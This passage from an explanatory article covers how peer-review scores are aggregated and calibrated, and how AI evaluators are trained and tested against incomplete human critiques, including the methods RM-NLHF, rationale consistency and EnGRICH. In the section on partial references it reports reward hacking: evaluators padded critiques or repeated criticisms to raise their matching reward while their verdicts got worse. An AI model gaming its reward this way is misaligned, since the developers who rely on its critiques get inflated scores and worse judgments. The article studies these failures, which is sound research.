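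They then applied the method to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference, where reviewers scored papers on five criteria. The method selected 79.2% of the papers that had been accepted, so about 135 of the 649 acceptances in the data would have changed. The data included no independent measure of quality, so the result doesn't show that the new list was better.

The new scores differed from the reviewers' own by an average of only 0.47 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Differences in weighting may therefore cause only a small part of the disagreement between reviewers, though a function this flexible would fit fairly closely in any case.

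A larger problem is that reviewers also disagree about the criterion scores. The proof of the three conditions assumes that all reviewers give a paper the same score on each criterion, such as novelty or experiments. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) shows that all three conditions can fail without this assumption. Even when every reviewer gives a paper the same overall score, the method can return a different one. A tiny change in one paper's criterion scores can also greatly change the result for an unrelated paper. The organisers of AAAI 2022 used the method to flag reviews with unusual weightings, which seems safer than using it to replace scores.

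### The mean, the median and harsh critics

The mean uses every score, but one extreme score can move it a long way. A paper scored 8, 8, 3 and 8 has a mean of 6.75 and a median of 8. As Barceló and colleagues point out, a paper scored 8, 8, 9 and 8 also has a median of 8, so the median doesn't show that one reviewer thought the first paper was bad. The median also wastes information. If critics' errors follow a normal distribution, the median of three scores is about as noisy as the mean of 2.2 scores.

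The median resists exaggeration. If two critics give a 7 and the third thinks the work deserves a 5, the third can pull the mean from 6.3 down to 5 by giving a 1, but the median stays at 7. For severity ratings, a lone extreme score is a good reason to re-examine the flaw, because that critic may have noticed a consequence the others missed.

Both methods treat a harsh critic's 5 and a generous critic's 5 as the same. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) describes several corrections for this. Some add or subtract a constant for each reviewer, some also stretch or compress the reviewer's scale, and others use only the order in which a reviewer ranked papers. NeurIPS has corrected scores since at least 2002, and *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014) explains that area chairs see the original and corrected scores side by side.

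These corrections need more data than most reviewers provide. Ding, Kamath and colleagues note in *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) that reviewers typically handle one to six papers each. They quote John Langford, who chaired ICML in 2012, as saying that his team tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

The variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS 2014 (1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for personal opinion) show how this can happen. Suppose that a conference assigns papers at random and subtracts each reviewer's average score from all of that reviewer's scores. With m papers per reviewer, the correlation between one corrected score and the paper's quality is:

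√((1 − 1/m) × 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27))

With four papers per reviewer, this is 0.61. The uncorrected scores do better, at √(1.28 / 2.79) = 0.68. A reviewer's average over four papers depends heavily on how good those papers are, so subtracting it removes real differences in quality along with the leniency. The correction starts to help only at about 12 papers per reviewer.

More careful models compare reviewers on the papers they share and make smaller adjustments when data is scarce. But even if they removed leniency perfectly, the correlation would rise only to 0.71. Ding and colleagues suggest using reviewers' records from other conferences, and their simulations show a benefit.

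Raters' harshness matters more when they rate critiques than when they rate papers. Goldberg and colleagues found that the variance in harshness was about 0.45 times the variance in quality when people other than the authors rated reviews, compared with 0.19 for the papers at NeurIPS 2014. Annotators like HelpSteer3's, with roughly 35 critiques each, provide enough data to try correcting for harshness.

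*Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (Lu and Kong, 2023) describes a method that needs no history. Reviewers predict each other's scores, and the method uses the predictions to correct for superficial influences such as the author's name. In theory, this ranks papers more accurately than the average score does, even with few reviewers, but it relies on reviewers adjusting their predictions for those influences.

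### The Dawid-Skene model

The Dawid-Skene model, which fails on free text, suits verdicts because they fall into fixed categories. It works in four steps:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the true label.
2. Estimate each critic's error rates, such as how often that critic rejects work whose true label is "accept".
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to critics with lower error rates.
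4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose that critic A is right 90% of the time and critics B and C are each right 60% of the time. A rejects an answer and the other two accept it. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of rejection are:

(0.9 / 0.1) / (0.6 / 0.4)² = 9 / 2.25 = 4

Rejection is therefore right with a probability of 80%, although most of the critics voted to accept.

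Those error rates are hard to estimate. A critic who is right 60% of the time will get four verdicts out of four right 13% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time will make at least one mistake in 34% of sets of four. Four verdicts are therefore too few to distinguish the two critics reliably, even with an answer key. A five-grade scale makes this harder, because the full model has 20 separate error rates for each critic. A developer with little data can instead estimate one overall accuracy per critic, or give all critics equal weight, which for accept-or-reject verdicts usually amounts to majority voting.

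The model also assumes that critics make mistakes independently and that every item has one true label. If two thirds of annotators like detailed answers and one third like short ones, the model will treat the smaller group as inaccurate and give their votes less weight.

### Whether discussion corrects mistakes

Critics who discuss a disagreement may come to agree through correction or conformity. A reviewer might raise a score after learning that a supposedly missing experiment is in the appendix, or just because the other reviewers gave higher scores. Both changes increase agreement, but only the first uses new evidence about the work.

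Most reviewers don't change their scores. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019), Gao, Eger and colleagues studied reviews for ACL 2018, a major conference on language processing. Reviewers kept 3,377 of 3,870 overall scores, raised 245 and lowered 248. Similarly, *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) found changes to 1,193 of 12,154 reviews.

Gao and colleagues found that a reviewer's final score depended mainly on the initial score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. Author responses had a small effect, mostly on borderline papers. About 13% of overall scores changed, but only 5% of reviews had a change in any criterion score, such as soundness or originality. So most reviewers who changed their overall score didn't change any criterion score. This is consistent with conformity, but the reviewers may also have weighted the criteria differently or not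 bothered to update the form.

Kargaran and colleagues found that disagreement at ICLR fell by 9% to 10% overall, but by 41% to 48% for papers that became oral presentations and generally by less than 7% for rejected or withdrawn ones. This doesn't show that reviewers converge more on good papers, because a paper is more likely to become an oral if its low scores rise.

The direction of the changes suggests that rebuttals matter too. According to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, in 2025 reviewers raised half of the scores that were more than 2.5 points below a submission's other scores, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above. If reviewers were only conforming to each other, they would lower high scores as well, but authors have a reason to argue only against low ones.

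The same paper tests what conformity alone would do. In a simulated 2025 conference, each reviewer received the final score of a real review that had the same initial score and a similar distance from the other reviewers' average. The score changes carried no new information about the submission, but the correlation between two reviews still rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about 60% of the way to the real final figure of 0.33.

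However, selection became worse. The share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32%, ranked by what many independent reviewers would think of them, fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The simulation shows that agreement can rise substantially while decisions get worse. It doesn't show that real discussions do harm, because the simulation added no information and so couldn't have improved selection.

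Comparing separate panels is a better test of whether discussion mostly corrects mistakes. If it does, two panels that each discuss the same paper should agree more afterward. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. Beygelzimer and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Fogelholm and colleagues, which concluded that panel discussion did not improve the reliability of medical grant reviews. In mock grant panels that Pier and colleagues described in 2017, reviewers on the same panel agreed more after discussion, but different panels agreed less.

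One possible cause is that the first person to speak sways everyone else. Stelmakh and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at ICML 2020 by varying whether a reviewer with a positive or a negative opinion opened the discussion. According to Huang's summary, the trial found no evidence that the first speaker has a disproportionate influence. Reviewers could still adjust to each other in ways that don't depend on who speaks first.

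A developer can get much of the benefit of discussion, with less pressure on critics to conform, by having each critic give an independent verdict, read the others' points but not their verdicts, and then revise if they wish. Storing the original and revised verdicts shows which points changed critics' minds.

### Keeping the spread of verdicts

A developer doesn't have to reduce the verdicts to one. If three of four readers prefer story A, the training target can be 75% for A. The usual penalty for a predicted probability p is:

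−(0.75 × ln p + 0.25 × ln(1 − p))

The penalty is lowest, at 0.56, when the evaluator gives A a probability of p = 0.75. An evaluator that is 95% sure of A gets a penalty of 0.79, even though the majority preferred A. Training on the four verdicts separately has the same effect, because their average penalty is the same as the penalty on the combined verdict.

When only a few critics judge an item, the spread of their judgments is an unreliable measure of how much readers in general disagree. If readers are evenly divided, four chosen at random will still be unanimous 12.5% of the time, and three will be 25% of the time. An evaluator can learn the real division only from many similar items, so developers shouldn't discard the ones on which critics disagreed.

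A split can also come from error. If one of four critics prefers an answer only because they missed a false statement in it, a target of 75% teaches the evaluator to reproduce that mistake. The developer should first check the points the critics raised, then show all the critics the verified points and ask for their verdicts again. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to be about values, especially if the same critics favour the same qualities on other items.

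Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a conference could learn a separate mapping for each group of reviewers, such as theoretical and applied researchers, though how to do this efficiently is unsolved. An evaluator could similarly report that readers who want detail prefer one answer and readers who want brevity prefer the other.

Making everyone apply the same standard also has a drawback. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly if both judged papers by counting references, and that some variation can keep a particular type of paper from always being at a disadvantage.

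### Where extra critics help most

Another option is to collect more verdicts on borderline cases. Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues (2026), in *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking*, propose using a language model to predict which papers will be borderline before anyone reviews them, and assigning those papers an extra reviewer. Humans would still make every decision.

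The prediction was tested on 1,000 ICLR submissions. GPT-5-mini chose the better paper in 20,000 random pairs, and a statistical model turned these choices into a ranking. Of the 30% of papers ranked closest to the acceptance threshold, 41% were borderline according to the human scores and decisions, compared with 30% expected by chance. Removing one review also changed the predicted decision 2.4 percentage points more often for borderline papers than for others.

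For a conference with 30,000 papers and 9,000 spare reviews, the expected gain over placing those reviews at random is:

9,000 × (0.41 − 0.30) × 0.024 ≈ 24 decisions

The confidence interval for the last factor runs from 0.003 to 0.045, which gives about 3 to 45 decisions. Even this range is probably too high, because the calculation counts every changed decision as an improvement. The ranking would cost only about $3,600 for the whole conference. The team proposes hiding the ranking from decision-makers and assigning some extra reviews at random, so that a fourth review doesn't mark a paper as borderline.

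*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* estimates that raising the average for ICLR 2027 from 3.1 reviews per paper to 3.9 would take about 33,000 more reviews. In its simulation, this would raise the share of accepted papers that belonged on the list only from 58.5% to 60.8%. Changing to a coarser rating scale with four levels had lowered this share by 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points, so a finer scale could provide almost the same gain with no extra reviews.

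Epstein and colleagues also describe an earlier scheme that collects two human reviews first and then sends more reviewers to papers near the threshold. This can delay a conference, but it suits annotating AI answers, where deadlines are usually looser. If critics choose between two answers and are each right 70% of the time, the first two will agree on 58% of items. A third vote can't change the majority on those, so the developer needs it only for the other 42%. This gives the same majority verdicts with an average of 2.42 critics per item instead of 3. But the items with only two verdicts will all look unanimous, so a developer who wants to train on the spread of verdicts should collect a third on at least a random sample of those items.

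## Training AI evaluators on critiques that are incomplete

An AI evaluator that imitates human critiques learns to leave out the flaws that people leave out. It does better when it writes its own critique and is rewarded for points that a human also raised. Three methods from 2026 use this kind of reward with HelpSteer3 critiques, and each improved the evaluator in its developers' own experiments. They differ in how they treat a valid point that the human didn't raise. RM-NLHF can withhold a bonus because of it, rationale consistency ignores it if it comes late enough in the evaluator's list, and EnGRICH never counts it.

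### Imitating a partial list

In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the human critique serves as the correct text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its penalty at each step is:

−ln(probability of the word the human wrote)

A model trained on human critiques learns to predict where each critique ends, just as it learns to predict each word. If the human stopped after one flaw, training makes the model more likely to stop there, even when it could have reported a second.

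In the day-trip example, one critic in four noticed that the museum closes on Mondays. If that is the typical rate, an evaluator that imitates human critics perfectly will mention the closure in only a quarter of its critiques. A pool of ten sampled critiques would mention the closure with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%. But a flaw that one critic in a hundred notices would appear in only about 10% of such pools, and someone would still have to remove the false points.

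The annotation format also limits what a model can learn. Wang and colleagues asked for explanations of one or two sentences in HelpSteer3-Preference, so a model trained to imitate them learns to write one or two sentences however many flaws an answer has. They also encouraged annotators to check facts on the internet. An annotator who writes that no source supports a claim may have searched for one, but a model without a search tool can learn to write the same sentence without checking.

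Li and colleagues fine-tuned two open models to imitate about 12,000 human critiques and verdicts, then measured how often the models picked the better answer on seven benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model and rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for the 12-billion-parameter model. Training with the rationale-consistency reward on the same 12,000 pairs gave 65.9% and 66.6%. So imitation used the critiques less effectively than the reward did, at least for choosing between answers. The benchmarks don't measure how many flaws the models trained by imitation omitted.

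### A bonus for matching the main points

All three methods use a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The evaluator reads a question and two answers, and writes eight separate assessments, each with a critique and a verdict.
2. Each assessment earns a reward.
3. Training makes the assessments that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

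Only differences within the group matter. If all eight assessments earn the same reward, the evaluator learns nothing from that question.

RM-NLHF, the method Wang and colleagues introduced in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, uses this reward:

| Assessment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | −1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |
| Right verdict, F1 of 0.5 or less | 1 |
| Right verdict, F1 above 0.5 | 1 + λ |

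The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. GPT-5-mini computes the F1 by listing the "key arguments" (reasons strong enough to decide the comparison on their own) in the human's critique and the evaluator's. Two arguments match only if they make the same claim about the same answer and favour the same side.

The team chose this measure after comparing several on the 49 hand-labelled critiques. GPT-5-mini's grades matched the labels 86% of the time when it compared the critique's key arguments with those of a human critique, but only 49% of the time when it had no human reference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 92% and 73%. Even a partial human critique therefore gave the grading models information they lacked.

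An evaluator with the wrong verdict gets no credit for its reasons. The team justifies this by pointing out that wrong verdicts almost always came with critiques that didn't match the human's. This is partly a result of how matching is measured, because an evaluator that prefers the other answer will rarely argue for the human's side, however good its own arguments are. Still, the rule seems to help slightly, since giving the bonus regardless of the verdict lowered average accuracy from 63.4% to 62.8%.

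Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 comparisons in the training data had human critiques, which came from HelpSteer3. In one experiment, giving the bonus on those comparisons alone did worse than giving no bonus, which the team attributes to inconsistent rewards. They therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the question, the two answers and the evaluator's critique. The evaluator's critiques change during training, which makes a frozen predictor less accurate, so MetaRM keeps learning too.

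One test used critiques for only half of HelpSteer3. Adding MetaRM's predictions for the other half raised average accuracy from 53.5% to 55.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 61.7% to 63.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

To isolate the effect of the bonus, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter evaluator on the full data with and without it. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks averages 0.634 with the bonus, against a reported average of 0.616 without it, a gain of 1.9 percentage points. The paper's table gives the first average as 0.648, which would make the gain 3.2 points. The bonus raised accuracy on every benchmark, by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

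The evaluator was also more useful for training other models. The team trained one chatbot with the RM-NLHF evaluator and another with an evaluator trained only on verdicts. Across four AI judges, the first chatbot's answers won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and they were shorter on average.

### How a complete critic loses the bonus

As shown earlier, a complete evaluator has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p) against a reference that contains a share p of the valid points. This is above 0.5 only when p is above 1/3. The average peer review in Phan and colleagues' data fell short of that, so a complete evaluator would usually miss the bonus if a developer used single peer reviews as references. Nobody has measured p for critiques of AI answers.

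A special rule for serious errors makes the threshold stricter. If the human critique identifies a "fatal error", such as a critical factual mistake, GPT-5-mini discards the human's other points and counts only that one. Suppose the day-trip plan is one of two answers, the human rejects it because the museum is closed, and GPT-5-mini calls this fatal. One evaluator reports only the closure. Another also reports that the plan is over budget and that the answer breaks the word limit, and GPT-5-mini accepts all three as key arguments:

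F1 for the closure alone = 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1

F1 for all three flaws = 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.5

The first evaluator earns the bonus and the second doesn't, even though everything the second wrote is correct. More generally, an evaluator that finds all of the human's key points can still earn the bonus after adding one more point if the human made one, three if the human made two, and five if the human made three.

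In practice, focusing on key arguments prevents many such losses, because minor extra points don't count. Li and colleagues measured their 12-billion-parameter evaluator's agreement with human critiques in two ways. When they compared detailed lists of points, the average F1 was only 19%. When they used RM-NLHF's key arguments, 83% of the critiques behind right verdicts passed the 0.5 threshold. The two measures covered somewhat different cases, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Critics seem to agree far more on the deciding reason than on the full list of flaws.

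The rule may also affect the evaluator's tone. With the bonus, the evaluator used words such as "unusable", "critical" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from superficial praise to real diagnosis. But a reward that favours naming a single decisive error would likely cause the same shift, whether or not the error is that serious.

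### How many right verdicts have flawed critiques

Wang and colleagues summarise their case for the bonus by saying that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts come with flawed critiques, but the three individual rates they quote range from 26% to 44%. The "flawed" critiques include false ones and true but "nitpicky" ones, and may also include some that found a real flaw the human missed.

The main evidence that such mistakes are uncommon is the check on 49 cases, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model the team used to measure the rates, agreed with the labels on 45 when it compared key arguments. If its four errors were all rejections of good critiques, an evaluator measured at 26% might have a true rate of about 18%. But with so few cases, Gemini's real accuracy could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%, and an error rate of 19% could account for most of the 26%.

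The paper also doesn't report how many of the 49 critiques were good, or whether the measure erred more by accepting bad critiques or by rejecting good ones. One result suggests that most of the 49 were bad. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, agreed with the labels only 27% of the time when it judged critiques without a reference. If that was because it accepted nearly every critique, about 73% of them were flawed, and a measure that rejected them all would have agreed with the labels about 73% of the time. The reported agreement of 86% to 92% would then be less impressive.

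*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (by a different team, also Wang and colleagues) provides separate evidence that training on verdicts alone makes reasoning worse. It used DeepSeek-R1 to label common faults in evaluators' reasons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% before training to 62% after training on verdicts. This test checks for a defect in the reason itself, so a valid point doesn't fail just because the human omitted it.

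### Multiplying the verdict by the reasons

The same team's solution was to turn rationale consistency, their measure of how many human points an evaluator recovers, into a reward that also depends on the order of the reasons. The evaluator lists them from most to least important, and its reward is:

reward = average precision × outcome

The outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Each matched reason's score is the number of matches so far divided by the reason's position in the list. Average precision is the sum of these scores divided by the number of human points.

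Suppose the human list has four points and the evaluator gives five reasons. If its first, second and fourth reasons match:

average precision = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.69

If the same three matches come third, fourth and fifth:

average precision = (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36

An unmatched reason therefore lowers the reward only if it comes before a matched one. A complete evaluator can earn the full reward by listing the human's points first and everything else afterwards. But this ordering rewards the evaluator for predicting what people noticed, which may not be what matters most. If the human complained only about the length of the day-trip plan, an evaluator that listed the museum's closure first and the length second would get half the reward of one that listed them in the opposite order.

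Multiplying also makes omissions more harmful than they are in RM-NLHF, because a right verdict with no matching reason earns zero, the same as a wrong verdict. If an evaluator gives three valid reasons and each has a 30% chance of being on the human list, there is a 0.7³ = 34% chance that none will match. The HelpSteer3 lists combine three annotators' comments, which makes this much less likely. If three independent annotators each mention 30% of the valid points, each reason has a 66% chance of being on the combined list, and the evaluator would earn zero only 4% of the time.

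The team also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but the evaluator then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. Their main experiment compared the combined reward with an outcome reward in the same training pipeline:

| Test | 14B, outcome only | 14B, combined | 30B, outcome only | 30B, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
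| JudgeBench, code only | 85.7% | 90.5% | 76.2% | 95.2% |

The gains on JudgeBench are the most informative because its questions have verifiable answers. However, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the mathematics questions stayed at 82.1%.

Some of what the evaluator learned seems specific to HelpSteer3. On that dataset, the combined reward raised the share of points from human critiques that the evaluator recovered from 25% to 37%, while the outcome reward lowered it to 21%. On creative writing, with different annotators, the share was 24% before training, 25% with the combined reward and 17% with the outcome reward. So on creative writing, the combined reward avoided the decline seen with the outcome reward but barely improved on the untrained model. The evaluator may have learned which flaws HelpSteer3 annotators tend to mention, or the training data may have taught it little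 about creative writing.

Even so, the evaluator was more useful for training a chatbot to write creatively. A chatbot trained with it scored 69.1% on a creative-writing test, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the outcome-only evaluator. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

### Checklists for data without critiques

EnGRICH replaces the human's list with a checklist that a model can write for any pair of answers. Li and colleagues built it in four steps:

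1. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the 12,000 human critiques into checklists of key points.
2. A smaller model learned to write such checklists from the question and the two answers alone, with one to five points in each.
3. Another model, the verifier, learned to label each point on a checklist as matched, missing or misstated in an evaluator's critique.
4. During training, the evaluator earned 1 + 0.5q for a right verdict, where q measures how well its critique covered the checklist.

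With m matched points, u missing points and e misstated points, the score is:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a checklist has five points and a critique matches three, misses one and misstates one, q is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. Points that aren't on the checklist don't count toward q, so adding five of them to the critique leaves q at 0.67 whether they are true or false.

Disagreement can still affect the reward through the checklist. If an annotator's false criticism reaches the checklist, an evaluator that correctly contradicts it will get a "misstated" label. When the other four points are matched, contradicting the false one gives a q of 0.80 and ignoring it gives 0.89, but the evaluator would get the highest reward by repeating it.

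The checklist writer also starts by imitating partial lists, so it is likely to omit flaws that people rarely mention. To counter this, the team kept training it along with the evaluator. A checklist gets a higher reward when it scores critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. On the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, it must also rank critiques in the same order as the human checklist does. The other 48,000 comparisons have only verdicts, so there the writer can add a point no annotator made if it helps separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

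This extra training seems to have been essential. When the team froze the checklist writer after the imitation stage, average accuracy fell from 69.2% to 66.2% for the 4-billion-parameter evaluator and from 70.3% to 66.7% for the 12-billion-parameter one. Training with an outcome reward alone gave 65.9% and 67.4%, so checklists learned only by imitation brought little or no benefit. Omissions may be one reason, but the writer also had to handle mathematics and safety questions from sources outside HelpSteer3.

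EnGRICH also gives the evaluator another try when all eight of its assessments of a question reach the wrong verdict. The evaluator first sees the checklist and the labels for one of its failed critiques. If the new verdict is right, the new assessment replaces the failed one. This added about one percentage point of accuracy for each model. But human verdicts are noisy, and eight assessments that all disagree with one are some evidence that it is wrong. If it is, the extra try could teach the evaluator to find reasons for a mistaken verdict.

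### A less favourable comparison

Li and colleagues also trained evaluators with the two other methods. Their results are average accuracies on the seven benchmarks:

| Training | Comparisons used | 4B model | 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitation | 12,000 | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Outcome reward | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale consistency | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
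| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Here neither RM-NLHF nor rationale consistency clearly beat the outcome reward, although both did in their developers' own papers. The test put rationale consistency at a disadvantage because it needs human critiques and so could use only 12,000 comparisons, a fifth of the data. It still did about as well as the outcome reward, which may mean that critiques make training more efficient. To find out, Li and colleagues would have needed to train with an outcome reward on the same 12,000 comparisons.

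RM-NLHF used all 60,000 comparisons, so a lack of data explains less of its result. But it had a third as many human critiques as the original study, and Li and colleagues trained only small add-on modules, not the models' own weights. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, so the size of the gain in each of the three papers is uncertain until other teams repeat the experiments.

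EnGRICH's tests give a better estimate of how much its reward for reasons contributes. Removing only the q term lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger, close to the corrected gain of 1.9 points from RM-NLHF's bonus.

### Why a partial reference still teaches

Omissions in the reference weaken the training signal more than they distort it. Suppose that in each of 100 cases an evaluator writes two critiques, one identifying a real flaw and one alleging a false flaw. If the reference contains the real flaw 30% of the time and never contains the false one, the true critique scores higher in 30 cases and the two tie in the other 70. Even if 5% of references contained the false flaw, training would still favor the true critique about six times as often as the false one.

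The signal is less reliable for choosing between two real flaws. If half of critics mention that an answer is too long and 5% mention that its prices are added up incorrectly, an evaluator that can report only one flaw will get more reward for reporting the length. The reward doesn't account for which flaw is more serious.

Whether it learns to report both depends on what an extra point costs. Suppose that an evaluator has listed n points, that M of them match, and that the reference has h points. Its F1 is 2M / (n + h). Adding a point that has a chance r of being in the reference raises the expected F1 if:

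2(M + r) / (n + h + 1) > 2M / (n + h), which simplifies to r > F1 / 2

An evaluator with an F1 of 0.4 should therefore add a point only if that point has more than a 20% chance of being in the reference. It would report a flaw that half of critics mention and leave out one that 5% mention, even if it were certain that both were real. RM-NLHF's threshold changes the exact cutoff but creates the same kind of incentive.

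Recall removes this incentive, since adding a point can never lower it. But it also encourages the evaluator to add any point that has even a slight chance of a match. Wang and colleagues tried recall first, and their evaluator learned to write too many criticisms. Its training reward rose while its accuracy on benchmarks fell.

F1 reduced the reward for padding but didn't end it. Late in long training runs, the evaluator began repeating the same criticism, and its critiques became very long. Its reward for matching rose while its verdicts got worse, so the team told GPT-5-mini to give zero to any critique that repeats itself.

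Like recall, EnGRICH's score does not penalize points outside the checklist, so a model could try to raise its score by padding its critiques with guesses. Even so, Li and colleagues found that EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those from the other methods, possibly because a checklist has at most five points and a long list of guesses would therefore gain little. Training was also only a single pass through the data, and padding might appear in a longer run.

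### Rewards that spare valid extra points

The rewards tested so far treat an unmatched point the same way whether it is true or false, apart from EnGRICH's penalty for contradicting the checklist:

| Reward | Effect of a valid point missing from the reference | Effect of a false point | Tested as a reward in these papers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | None | None | Yes, and it led to padding |
| F1 above 0.5 | Can lose the bonus | Can lose the bonus | Yes, in RM-NLHF |
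| Average precision | None if listed after all the matches | None if listed after all the matches | Yes, in rationale consistency |
| Checklist score | None | None unless it contradicts the checklist | Yes, in EnGRICH |
| Recall with a limit on points | Uses up a place | Uses up a place | No, only as a test of evaluators |
| F1 with a check of unmatched points | None if the checker confirms it | Lowers the score | No |

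Only the last design in the table distinguishes correct criticisms that the human missed from false ones that the evaluator made up. Suppose an evaluator makes four criticisms of the day-trip plan: the museum is closed, the plan is over budget, the answer is too long, and the castle doesn't admit visitors. The human mentioned only the length, so ordinary precision is 1/4. A checker would confirm the first two points and reject the claim about the castle. Leaving the confirmed points out of the calculation raises precision to 1/2, because only the false claim then counts against the evaluator.

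A good enough checker is hard to find. In the test on 49 critiques, models that judged without a human reference did much worse than models that had one. Current models are stronger and might do better, especially if they can run code or search the web. But an evaluator in training tends to learn which false points a checker accepts. Leaving confirmed points out of the calculation limits this risk, because a false point that the checker accepts then adds no reward. Rewarding confirmed points would encourage the evaluator to produce as many of them as possible.

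A similar idea is already used in mathematics. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a second model to penalise an evaluator for reporting errors that don't exist. This approach suits mathematical proofs because a checker can settle whether a step is wrong, whereas it is much harder to settle whether a story drags.

Developers can also keep the existing rewards and improve the references. If four critics each find 30% of the flaws, a merged list contains about 76% of them. If the list has no false points, an evaluator that finds every flaw would have an F1 of 2 × 0.76 / 1.76 = 0.86, well above RM-NLHF's threshold. HelpSteer3 has several annotators' comments on each comparison, so a team could train one evaluator against a single annotator's points and another against the merged list, with everything else the same. None of the three papers reports this comparison, which would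 directly measure how much incomplete references limit an evaluator.

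## Testing an AI evaluator when human critiques disagree

Because human critiques disagree, how closely an AI evaluator matches them doesn't prove that it is good or bad. Developers can compare the evaluator's critique with one human's, check whether the evaluator agrees with a group of humans as well as another human does, plant errors for it to find, or test whether its critiques lead to better work. Planted errors give the clearest results, but only for mistakes that are easy to define.

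### Similarity to one human critique

The simplest test compares the evaluator's critique with one human critique of the same work. Some measures that compare whole texts barely distinguish a review of the right paper from a review of another. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing the human review with a review of a different paper lowered BERTScore, a common similarity measure, by only 1.8 to 2.6 points. Matching the individual points made in each review distinguishes them much better. When Liang and colleagues made a similar swap, hardly any points matched.

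A match between a point in the evaluator's critique and one in a human critique is fair evidence that the evaluator noticed something a person would notice. An unmatched point could be false or trivial, or it could be a real flaw that the human missed, so this test is better for comparing evaluators than for deciding whether one is good enough to use.

### Comparison with a held-out human

When several people have criticised the same work, a developer can find out how well a human would do on the similarity test:

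1. Set aside one human critique.
2. Score it against the remaining human critiques.
3. Score the evaluator's critique against those same remaining critiques.
4. Repeat with each human critique set aside in turn, and compare the averages.

Steps 2 and 3 should use the same references. Suppose that four critics and the evaluator each find 30% of the flaws, and that all flaws are equally easy to find. A held-out critic's point has a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance of appearing in at least one of the other three critiques. If the developer scored the evaluator against all four critiques, each of the evaluator's points would have a 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% chance of a match. The evaluator would look 10 percentage points better than an equally skilled human.

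An AI evaluator that matches other critics as well as a human does may still be better or worse than the human. In the study by Kim and colleagues, AI and human reviewers matched other humans about equally well, but scientists rated GPT-5.2's criticisms higher. An evaluator that reports only obvious flaws can match other critics better than a more thorough human does.

Human critics can also all miss a valid point. The benchmark by Deng and colleagues skips any category of criticism that the human reviews don't cover. As Phan and colleagues point out, an evaluator therefore can't earn credit for finding a problem that every human overlooked.

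### Scoring humans and AI against one list

Phan and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring humans and AI systems against the same list of flaws, made up of those that any of them raised and that a model judged valid. Across 600 papers, human reviews found 31% of the critical flaws on average. The best specialised AI reviewer, Reviewer2, found 64%. Reviewer2 prompts a language model to write questions about a paper and then answer them.

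The human figure probably describes a single review rather than all of a paper's reviews combined. Phan and colleagues give no formula for the average, but they describe the result as a comparison with "individual human reviewers". The spread of the scores also supports this reading. The human figure had a standard deviation of 0.16 across papers, about half the 0.33 for DeepReview, an AI system with a similar average. Averaging the scores of four independent reviews per paper would halve the spread.

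The low overlap between human reviewers fits less well. If four reviewers each found 30% of the flaws independently, 46% of the flaws on their combined list would have come from more than one reviewer. The actual share was 16%.

If 31% is the figure for one reviewer, four independent reviewers would together find about 77% of the critical flaws (1 − 0.69⁴), more than Reviewer2 did. In the two papers that Phan and colleagues describe in detail, the human panel and Reviewer2 found the same number of valid flaws. The result therefore suggests that Reviewer2 finds more flaws than a single reviewer, but it doesn't suggest that Reviewer2 could replace a panel.

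The size of its lead also depends on which model extracts and checks the flaws. The team repeated the analysis on 150 papers with three different models:

| Model that checked the flaws | Critical flaws found by humans | Critical flaws found by Reviewer2 |
|---|---|---|
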